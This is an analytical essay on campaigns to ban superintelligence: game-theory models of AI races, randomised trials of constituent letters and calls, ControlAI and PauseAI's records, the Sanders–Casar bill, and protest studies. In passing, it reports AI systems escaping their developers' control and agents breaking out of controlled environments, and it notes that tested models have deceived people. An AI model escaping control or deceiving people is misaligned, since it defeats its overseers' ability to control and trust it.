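Gilens answered that it isn't influence when people get what they want because richer people want it too. That seems right, but the distinction matters less to a campaign that only wants its law passed. On AI, the survey study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support for regulation among elites and everyone else, although elites were less likely than others to put safety before innovation.

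The finding also concerns the opinions people give pollsters, whereas campaigners are trying to organise people. Gilens and Page found that interest groups with a mass membership did have some influence, but business groups had nearly twice as much.

### A rival abroad

Letters can at most change the policy of the writer's own government. After the 2025 call for a ban, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a moratorium in one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. On this view, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither would keep to a treaty.

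Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that this depends on how bad losing control would be. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too when

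C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × q − 1

C is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched (q = 0.5), the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If one state pauses, the other does better to pause too when losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one state races, the other does better to pause only when that ratio is at least about 8.9. Both states therefore race below 1.6, and both pause above 8.9, even without trusting each other. Between those values, either outcome is stable and the result depends on trust, so inspections and diplomacy could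 decide it.

If one state is well ahead, another possible outcome in the model is that the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is what American critics fear most.

The paper shows that racing need not be rational, but it gives less evidence on whether governments will stop. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The model leaves out domestic politics and third countries. In it, a state that pauses can still win later, and safely, so the result supports a temporary pause better than a ban with no end date. Roussel and colleagues' evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control includes Biden's executive order, which Trump has rescinded.

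Campaigners could still affect the outcome if they changed leaders' beliefs about how dangerous superintelligence is, but they would have to do so in more than one country. PauseAI wants a treaty for this reason, and da Rui and Fournes regard the Chinese threat as partly self-fulfilling, because American talk of a race gives China a reason to race. As evidence that China might cooperate, they cite its 2025 safety framework, which lists loss of control among the risks. They also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and the Chinese government tolerates little independent protest, so mass pressure is weakest in China, where the campaign may need it most.

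Some AI safety researchers also fear that if a treaty stopped companies, military laboratories would continue the research in secret, where outsiders could not check its safety. Others would welcome a move to secret research, because small teams that cannot share results or raise money would progress much more slowly.

### What slowing down would cost

The Trump administration objects to the goal itself. According to Time (2026), it aims to keep America's lead in AI, spread American chips and software abroad, and extend the country's military and economic edge. In a memo quoted by City Journal, the White House promises "a new era of human flourishing" from winning the race. Executive Order 14409 rejects burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, though it includes measures against national security risks. On this view, a pause would give up growth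 and new medicines and let a rival control the most powerful technology.

Many voters share part of this view. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports a June 2026 survey in which 43% of American adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%).

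The medical argument has the most moral force. When Ansari called for a pause, someone who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people now alive as it would lose. On this measure, people should accept the delay if they think a year of safety research would achieve that, but not if they think extinction is very unlikely or safety research is useless.

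Campaigners usually reply that a ban would leave ordinary medical AI alone, which is a fair defence of a narrow ban but a weaker defence of the bill now before Congress. The House version would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold, even for medical research, until a new American department had its staff and safety rules in place. The pause would depend on that department's readiness and would not require China to stop too, so a supporter of PauseAI's treaty could reasonably oppose the bill.

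### Which doubts the evidence can settle

Evidence on participation can test most of the first four doubts. Experiments can show whether constituents' messages change votes or only produce polite replies. The history of other movements can show whether protests cost moderate allies their access, whether broad coalitions keep to their original demand and how often organised citizens beat a richer opponent. Polls can track whether Republican support falls as Democrats take up the cause.

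Whether China would keep to a treaty depends on its leaders and on inspection, and whether the delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much good AI would do. Studying letters or marches can't answer those questions. Someone who agrees with the administration has good reason to oppose the letters even if they are effective.

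## Whether messages from constituents change how legislators act

Legislators who get many letters in favour of a bill may vote for it because of the letters, or they may have received the letters because their supporters like to write to them. Researchers can separate the two explanations with a field experiment that randomly selects which legislators a real campaign will contact. Apart from that contact, the two groups should differ only by chance, so the campaign probably caused any large gap between their votes.

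Few experiments have tested whether messages from constituents change how legislators act. *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found two randomised trials of such messages that recorded how legislators voted, one in New Hampshire and one in Michigan. In a related trial in New Mexico, researchers sent legislators the results of a survey of their constituents.

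### Trials in three state legislatures

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the New Hampshire trial, published in 2009, with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the American education advocacy group 50CAN, the coalition's email software sent supporters' messages only to a randomly chosen group of the 120 legislators in the sample. Each legislator in that group received about three emails. Bergan later wrote in *Contacting your legislator?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

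Three emails seem too few to have done that, even though a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The sample was also small. If half of the 120 legislators received emails and about half of all the legislators backed the bill, the 95% margin of error is roughly 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points.

In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. 50CAN reports that legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote for the spending if their constituents supported it. Among the other legislators, votes had almost no correlation with constituents' support. The effect can't be expressed as a single percentage-point figure, because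 the results gave some legislators a reason to vote yes and others a reason to vote no.

A 2014 reanalysis put the effect at nearly twice the original estimate, on the theory that legislators had shared the results with colleagues in the other group. But Coppock (2016) reported in *Information Spillovers* that a coding error had made results in his reanalysis incorrect, so the larger figure is unreliable.

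The Michigan trial most closely resembles what campaigners ask of supporters. In 2011 a coalition was pressing for Matt's Safe School Law, which would require every public school to have a policy against bullying. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to a control group or one of three groups that were to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Legislators in the three groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

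If the legislators were split into four equal groups, 111 were contacted and 37 were not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of up to 19 points. Bergan and Cole reduced theirs by adjusting for party, voting record and other characteristics. *Writing Your Representatives* describes the Michigan and New Hampshire effects as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. But small trials tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the true effects are probably smaller than 12 and 20 points.

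Bergan (2015), in *constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so seldom that a handful of calls is enough to influence their votes. Legislators assigned to receive 65 calls showed a slightly weaker effect than those assigned fewer, though the trial was too small to measure such differences. This supports the campaigners' claim that early messages count for most, but it also suggests that adding more soon achieves little.

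### When the message comes from a lobbyist

Lobbyists have had less success in experiments. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four trials in two unnamed state legislatures and found no effect in any trial.

The first experiment took place in a southern state in 2016 and covered 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed randomly chosen members in their offices. His briefings lowered the chance that a member would cosponsor a bill by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect was probably between a 5-point decrease and a 3-point increase.

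The other three took place in a northern state, where lobbyists emailed legislators about funding for higher education and asked them to tweet their support. In 2016 and 2017, a college's lobbyist sent one-page research sheets to randomly chosen legislators, from a sample of 210 in the first year and 206 in the second. The estimated effects on tweeting were −1.4 points (standard error 1.4) and −0.9 points (standard error 1.7). In 2018, the president of a trade association emailed about half of 196 legislators, and none of the 196 tweeted. These are weak tests of persuasion because hardly any legislators tweeted about the funding, whether or not they received a briefing.

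Camp and colleagues say the veterans' briefing did work when a legislative staffer gave it. Members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer covered, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But the staffer happened to get more popular bills, and adjusting for that reduced the effect to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1), which chance could easily explain. The claim is still plausible, because an earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points.

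None of the four trials tested messages from ordinary constituents, so they do not contradict the Michigan result. Camp and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Yan that tested phone calls from constituents and from an interest group's employee. The employee's calls made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that the constituents' calls persuaded them.

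ControlAI's private briefings are more like the visits by Camp and colleagues' lobbyists than the Michigan calls, but they come at an earlier stage. The lobbyists spoke about bills that were already written, while ControlAI introduces most of the legislators it briefs to a subject on which they have no settled view. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more at that early stage.

### What a message tells a legislator

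A constituent, unlike a lobbyist, can give a legislator direct evidence of what a voter wants. Politicians and their staff often misjudge what voters want. In one survey of senior congressional staff, those whose own opinions differed from their constituents' were worse at estimating local opinion. So were those who had more contact with corporate and conservative groups than with liberal and citizens' groups. The New Mexico trial suggests that legislators change their votes when someone corrects such mistakes.

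This would explain why a few calls had as much effect in Michigan as many. A legislator who assumed that nobody cared about a bullying bill would have learned otherwise from the first few callers, and little more from the sixtieth. It also suggests that a letter about superintelligence works mainly by showing that a voter cares, and less by describing the danger.

Messages can also mislead legislators, because the people who write are not a random sample of voters. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) cites research showing that American legislators systematically misjudge opinion in their districts, and that the errors are associated with one party's supporters writing more than the other's. *Reaching across the aisle* (Page and Ruebeck, 2023) reports online experiments with 25,000 Americans. Among people who already believed that humans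 cause climate change, an invitation from a Democrat raised the share who emailed Congress by 5.8 percentage points for liberals but only 2.1 points for conservatives. A campaign that spreads among progressives will probably reach Democratic legislators first, although a treaty would also need Republican votes.

Legislators may also discount messages that take little effort to send. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that the volume of email stopped being informative once sending another message took almost no effort, so trust in the sender now matters more. In its survey of state legislators, more messages had no effect on responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on responses to less prominent ones. Da Rui and Fournes are probably right to expect representatives to judge a campaign by the effort behind it, but they probably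 overestimate how much its volume matters.

### Letters, calls and visits

No trial has settled which kind of message works best, so advocates usually rely on what congressional staff say. The best-known source is a 2011 survey of senior staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, staff rated visits from constituents as more influential than individually written messages, followed by lobbyists and then form letters, though most still gave form letters some influence. Post, email and phone calls differed little, though calls came last. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* quotes figures in which 88% of staff said that personalised emails influenced the member they worked for, but only 19% said the emails had a lot of influence.

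On this evidence, ControlAI's one-minute template is the least effective way for a supporter to contact a legislator, and a meeting is the most effective. The ranking is plausible, since a visit is hard to fake and shows that the visitor cares. But an elected politician's employee can hardly say that constituents are ignored, and may not know why the politician voted a certain way. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists said policymakers listen to them more than to constituents.

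Experiments on who gets a meeting show that congressional staffers' answers can be misleading. When the political scientist Michelle Chin asked 96 staffers to fill in a mock schedule, they favoured constituents most, and large donors had no statistically significant advantage over small ones. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested real behaviour. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members, randomly describing them as either constituents or donors. According to 50CAN's summary, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often for those described as donors.

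A friendly reply is also poor evidence that a letter changed how a legislator acts. Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and colleagues sent all 100 senators letters for and against immigration. 50CAN reports that senators were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done for immigrants when they answered the letter in favour. Campaigners who count sympathetic replies may therefore be including senators who reply just as sympathetically to the other side.

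The trials don't settle whether a supporter should spend an hour on a personal letter. The New Hampshire emails, which produced the larger of the two measured effects, were probably mostly form letters, though Bergan's paper does not specify. In Michigan, callers needed only to give their names and urge support. In both trials, real constituents wrote or called about a particular bill before the vote. By contrast, *Writing Your Representatives* notes that the form letters from ControlAI and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies expressed general concern and did not ask for a vote on any bill. Supporters have had a specific bill they can name since September 2026.

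### What one message might be worth

The Michigan result allows a rough estimate of the value of a message to the US House of Representatives about a ban on superintelligence. Only the first row below is based on a measured effect, and the other rows depend largely on guesses.

| What one message does | Assumptions | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a Michigan legislator's vote | The 12-point effect is real, and each of 22 calls contributed equally | 1 in 183 |
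| Changes a US House member's vote | Influence shrinks in proportion to the number of constituents, which is about eight times that of a Michigan House member | 1 in 1,500 |
| Does so despite more competition | Heavier mail and lobbying in Congress halve the effect | 1 in 3,000 |
| Decides a close vote | All 435 members vote and every total from 193 to 242 in favour is equally likely, so there is a 1-in-50 chance that the bill would otherwise fall one vote short | 1 in 150,000 |
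| Decides the bill's fate in the House | There is a 1-in-10 chance that the House holds a vote that close | 1 in 1.5 million |

*Writing Your Representatives* uses a more detailed model, which assumes smaller effects than the trials measured and includes data from past votes in Congress. It estimates that changing one outcome in Congress takes 2.2 million messages, with a 90% range from 810,000 to 17 million. The two estimates are close but not independent, because both draw on the Michigan trial and the halving in the third row comes from this paper's model.

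Both estimates probably overstate the effect of messages. If half of the 200,000 messages sent with ControlAI's tools had reached House members just before a vote on a ban, the third row implies that they would have won about 33 extra votes, which is hard to believe. Camp and colleagues give a general reason for doubt, called the piranha problem. Party leaders, lobbyists, the press and constituents all try to influence the same vote, and they cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on it.

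The weakest assumption behind the table's measured row is that every call counts equally. If the first few calls produced the whole effect in Michigan, a message has much more effect than the table suggests on an office that has never heard about superintelligence, and much less on one that has already received 200 messages.

Suppose a message has only a tenth of the estimated effect, and a bill that passes the House has a one-in-ten chance of getting through the Senate and past the president. The chance that one message produces the law falls to about 1 in 150 million. Someone who believes the law would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would still expect the message to save about half a life on average, which is well worth three minutes. Someone who thinks the law would do more harm than good can use the same arithmetic to justify writing against it. The result depends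 more on what the writer believes about the law than on how effective letters are.

### From state bills to a national ban

Bergan warned that constituents' messages would presumably have less effect on publicised and polarising issues. The bullying bill got little press coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. It met modest opposition, though at least one conservative Christian group campaigned against it and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. A ban on superintelligence would face opposition from the Trump administration and some of the world's richest companies.

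A message to Congress also competes with far more messages. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts per week for a typical member's office in 2013 and guesses that the number is now around 3,000. At that rate, twenty-two calls would be less than 1% of a week's contacts.

Congressional offices still count messages on prominent issues. The Washington Examiner's *Off the Hook* describes staff tallying calls for and against bills. When Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one office sorted its correspondence by whether the writer wanted to keep the law, thought repeal did not go far enough or supported the bill. Its staff estimated from this that most of the constituents who wrote opposed the bill. But an industry can pay for calls to raise the count for its side. The Washington Examiner reports that telemarketing firms generate many of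 the calls to Congress. Bergan and Cole's calls came from a consulting firm's phone bank, and AI companies could easily hire one.

The People's Vote campaign wanted a second referendum on Brexit, a very prominent issue at the time. In July 2019 it emailed a random four-fifths of 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues found that 3.4% of those emailed wrote to their MP through the campaign's website, against 0.1% of the rest. The 3.4% is somewhat higher than the 2% of subscribers who act when ControlAI asks them to.

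The emails produced an estimated 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each. Even so, Britain left the EU without a second referendum, though the campaign had believed it was only seven MPs short of a majority. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues did not measure MPs' votes, and one defeat can't show that the messages had no effect.

The industry's money may matter less than it appears to. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which models votes in Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, finds that lobbying has a modest effect and often pushes legislators towards their district's opinion. Cohen and Struthers studied California climate bills from 2001 to 2020 in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* and found that groups with few resources could be effective even when others lobbied. Neither study was a randomized experiment, and *Lobbying and Democracy*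 uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for meetings with lobbyists. The two studies give some reason to think that a rich opponent can lose, but little evidence about whether letters would be the cause.

Campaigners want superintelligence to become a major political issue, but a single letter probably has the most influence while the issue is obscure, before legislators have heard from many constituents or learned their party's position. Letters are therefore likely to help more in securing the first hearings and cosponsors than in winning a final vote on a ban, when party leaders and the industry will be pressing every undecided member.

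State legislatures are a closer match to the trials. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing an outcome in Michigan's legislature takes about 17,000 messages, less than a hundredth of its figure for Congress. A state cannot negotiate a treaty or stop companies elsewhere, but New York has already passed a law on the most advanced AI models. A supporter who wants a letter to have a fair chance of mattering would do best to write to a state legislator about a particular AI bill shortly before the vote.

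## What letters about superintelligence have achieved so far

No group campaigning against superintelligence has published a trial like the one in Michigan, so anyone judging the letters has to rely on the public record. Messages and meetings matter least, because a campaign can produce as many as its staff and supporters have time for. A legislator's signature on a statement matters more because it declares support, though usually at little risk to the legislator. A law matters most because it changes what companies may do. So far the campaign has produced plenty of messages and meetings and, in Britain, a fair amount of declared support from legislators, but no country has banned superintelligence.

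### Britain's hundred signatures

ControlAI began briefing legislators in November 2024, and it asks those in Britain to support a short statement. The statement cites experts who consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, welcomes specialised AI for science, medicine and public services, and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Signatories also ask the government to keep the promise, made in Labour's 2024 election manifesto, of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Labour MPs can therefore sign in support of their own party's pledge, and Conservatives can use it to point out that the government hasn't kept its promise.

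ControlAI now counts more than 100 MPs and peers as supporters, about 7% of the total. They include Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, and Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative. Outsiders can check the names, but the figures for briefings and messages come only from ControlAI. It says about half of the British legislators it briefed signed, so 100 signatures took roughly 200 briefings, unless some people signed without being briefed.

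ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support its campaign partly "because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". The briefings probably did more to win their support. According to García Martínez, constituents' emails picked up only after about 40 parliamentarians had signed. Several of the best-known supporters, including Lord Clement-Jones and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, sit in the House of Lords and have no constituents, while ControlAI's email tool sends messages to MPs. Letters may still have helped by persuading some MPs to accept a meeting.

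ControlAI could test how much the messages add by switching off its email tool in a random half of constituencies for three months. It would keep requesting meetings with MPs in all constituencies, then compare how many in each half accept and sign.

ControlAI's list of supporters has not yet produced a law. When it passed 100 names in December 2025, the government answered that existing rules covered AI. The government has still not introduced the legislation that its manifesto promised and the supporters asked for.

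ControlAI has also drafted a bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. It is a private member's bill, which an MP brings without the government's backing. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

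That text would not exist without ControlAI's staff. The letter-writers' contribution is less clear, because a bill needs only one willing MP to introduce it. ControlAI's 100 supporters asked for binding regulation, and many of them might oppose a ban, so they can't be counted as votes for the bill. A visitor to ControlAI's website could easily miss this, because the number of supporters appears just below a call to prohibit superintelligence.

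### A letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI made a narrower request in August 2025, when more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, co-hosted by the British government, Google and other companies had agreed to report publicly on the risks of their most advanced models and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its first safety document about three weeks later, and a fuller one at the end of April. The signatories wanted a clear commitment on when future reports would appear and more openness about who did the testing.

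Google told Time that it was keeping its commitments. But when it released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November, it published a safety report at the same time. The politicians appear to have got much of what they wanted within three months, unlike the signatories of ControlAI's statement.

Google had another reason to do this. At the end of July, a month before the letter became public, it had said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign have to give regulators a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time it goes on sale, so Google would probably have written the report anyway. The letter may have made the company more willing to publish it promptly, but Google has never said so, and journalists and researchers had been complaining about the delay since the spring.

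Outsiders could at least check whether Google had met the request, since a safety report is either published with the model or it isn't. The request was also far smaller than a pause, because Google could satisfy the signatories without training fewer models.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

One of the AI industry's biggest defeats in Congress had little to do with superintelligence. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar restriction to federal broadband funding, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the restriction.

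Many people more influential than an ordinary caller had asked for that. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders, and hundreds of state legislators objected too. Child-safety groups feared for laws that protect children online, and musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a state law against AI copies of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the restriction's main advocate, that would have cut it to five years and exempted some of these laws. A day later she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the restriction altogether.

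The opposition was less solid than the margin suggests. Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the restriction's supporters could see they were going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Most of the 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of what those senators had heard from constituents.

Calls may have helped persuade the few Republicans whose votes mattered. Leicht thinks the public opposition impressed senators because it looked genuine. But no one has published a count of calls by office or shown that the senators who received the most were the first to defect. The governors had already given Republicans a respectable reason to change their minds. Without the calls, the restriction would probably still have failed, though it might have survived in the weaker form that Blackburn and Cruz negotiated. Groups worried about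 superintelligence deserve even less credit, because PauseAI played only a tiny part and ControlAI had just begun working in the United States.

The vote left California free to pass a law on the most advanced AI models that September, and New York followed. But it only preserved powers the states already had, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

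### ControlAI in Washington

ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" and helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support a ban. The briefing figure combines members and staff, so it could include 80 members or only eight. The message count is more precise, but it comes from ControlAI's own software and does not show how many messages offices read or logged.

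| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from constituents | Thousands | More than 195,000 |
| Briefings | Roughly 200 legislators, if half of them signed | More than 100 members of Congress and staff |
| What ControlAI asks legislators to support | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | A ban on superintelligence |
| Declared supporters | More than 100 | No published total |

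ControlAI has no named supporters among American lawmakers after 195,000 messages, while its British results came from a small fraction of that number, together with a great many meetings. The comparison isn't a fair test, because Americans were asking for much more. A member of the House also represents several times as many people as an MP and hears from far more lobbyists. Still, if letters were the main source of support, that many would probably have won over some American lawmakers.

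The messages may have had effects that ControlAI can't list. An office that logs 50 letters on a subject may assign someone to follow it, or agree to a briefing it would otherwise have declined. ControlAI could provide evidence for this by publishing how many of its meetings were with offices that had recently received messages and how many were with offices that had not.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

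On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a measure that many letters from the movement's American supporters had requested. Sanders's office had announced the plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

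The definition changed between those dates. The summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals humans across most tasks. A court could have read the summary as banning a product already on the market.

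By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed this. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". A system that was exceptionally good at designing viruses but otherwise mostly ordinary could meet the second part of this definition. In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence more simply as AI too powerful for humans to control or turn off.

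The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Deception could be the broadest criterion, because researchers have repeatedly caught existing models deceiving people in tests. A strict reading might therefore ban systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

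A separate pause would apply to less capable models. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that. The Act's limit is therefore slightly lower than that of the March 2023 open letter, which set its limit at GPT-4. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set its rules, companies would submit their plans to it before developing a model and obtain its approval before releasing one.

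Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and ending its business for good.

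Some of the industry's own employees have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. More surprisingly, the chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI also had reservations, although he had called for an enforceable deal with China three weeks earlier. Roll Call reports that he praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", which legislators could quote as a reason not to cosponsor.

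### Whether letters prompted the Act

The sponsors have publicly given reasons other than constituents' letters. Sanders's office pointed to incidents that summer in which AI systems escaped their makers' control, and to companies' unkept promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Casar told his interviewer that news of such escapes "almost every few days" worried him.

That isn't conclusive, because politicians like to present a bill as a response to events, and few would announce that a lobbying campaign had persuaded them. ControlAI's supporters had also been asking for exactly this kind of law for about a year. The timing therefore fits the idea that letters made the sponsors more receptive to such a law and the incidents gave them an occasion to propose it.

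Sanders's history fits it less well. He told the Senate on 25 February that AI and robotics had begun "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). A month later, he introduced his moratorium on new data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026). Both the speech and the bill came before the summer's incidents. If any letters influenced Sanders, they were most likely the open letters of 2023 and 2025, which the bill cites.

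The number of constituents involved was probably small as well. Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population. If it produced the same share of ControlAI's 195,000 messages, its three members of Congress together received fewer than 400 over about a year, a tiny fraction of their mail. Sanders would probably have introduced some bill against advanced AI without the messages, although campaigners and their experts may well have influenced how far the bill went. His office could partly settle this by saying whom it consulted on the draft.

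Other legislators responded to the same events without supporting a ban. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up AI bills already before Congress, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments. A milder proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), had been pending for a year. Introduced by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, it would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

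The announcement led to new letters. On 10 September a user of Resistbot, a service that sends people's messages to officials, started an open letter called *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has drawn at least 271 signatures. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has a petition for the same bill, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which cites scientists who see a greater than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A bill can evidently spread the campaign's argument to people whom ControlAI and PauseAI had not recruited. But the petition appears on a page run by Daily Kos, a progressive website, so many of those who see it probably live in districts or states with Democratic legislators.

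### What happens to the bill in January

By November both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were in committee. Most bills never leave committee, and only a few per cent become law in a typical Congress. Congress numbers bills roughly in order of introduction, so members had introduced more than 5,000 Senate bills and 10,000 House bills before this one in less than two years. Roll Call's report on the launch names no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar.

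The sponsors said the Act should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both in November and will now choose the committee chairs, which makes a hearing far more likely. Passing the bill will be harder, even though 68% of likely voters supported the proposal in a poll reported by Common Dreams. Landes doubts that every Democrat would vote for a bill with 20-year prison sentences, and most legislation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Trump, who could veto the bill, told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence".

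The present Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce the Act under new numbers, and every cosponsor would have to sign up again. They could also change the text, for example by raising the computing threshold or tying the pause to a treaty with China. Letters that cite the current numbers, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, will then be out of date. Someone writing in December would do better to ask a legislator to cosponsor the new version in January, and can later check whether they did.

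## Whether protests change opinion and policy

Marches are harder to evaluate than letters because researchers can't assign real protests at random. People tend to march where and when opinion is already moving their way. Opinion in a town with a large protest might therefore have changed without it, and legislators might have changed their votes in response to whatever prompted the march. Researchers can adjust for income, past votes and similar differences, but not for causes they can't measure. The best studies instead use chance differences in protest size, usually caused by rain.

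### Rain on the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing federal income tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 Americans attended rallies against taxes and government spending. This was the first large national event of the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to the Democrats then in power. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared the 588 counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with 2,170 where it did not. Because wetter parts of the country may also vote differently, they adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain in April, so that the remaining differences in rainfall were mostly luck. The rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008.

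Rain cut attendance by about half, or 0.082% of a county's population. In the November 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in counties where it had not rained on the rallies, while the Democratic vote hardly differed. If rain affected the election only by keeping people away from the rallies, each protester added between 12 and 13 Republican votes (1.04 divided by 0.082), with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21.

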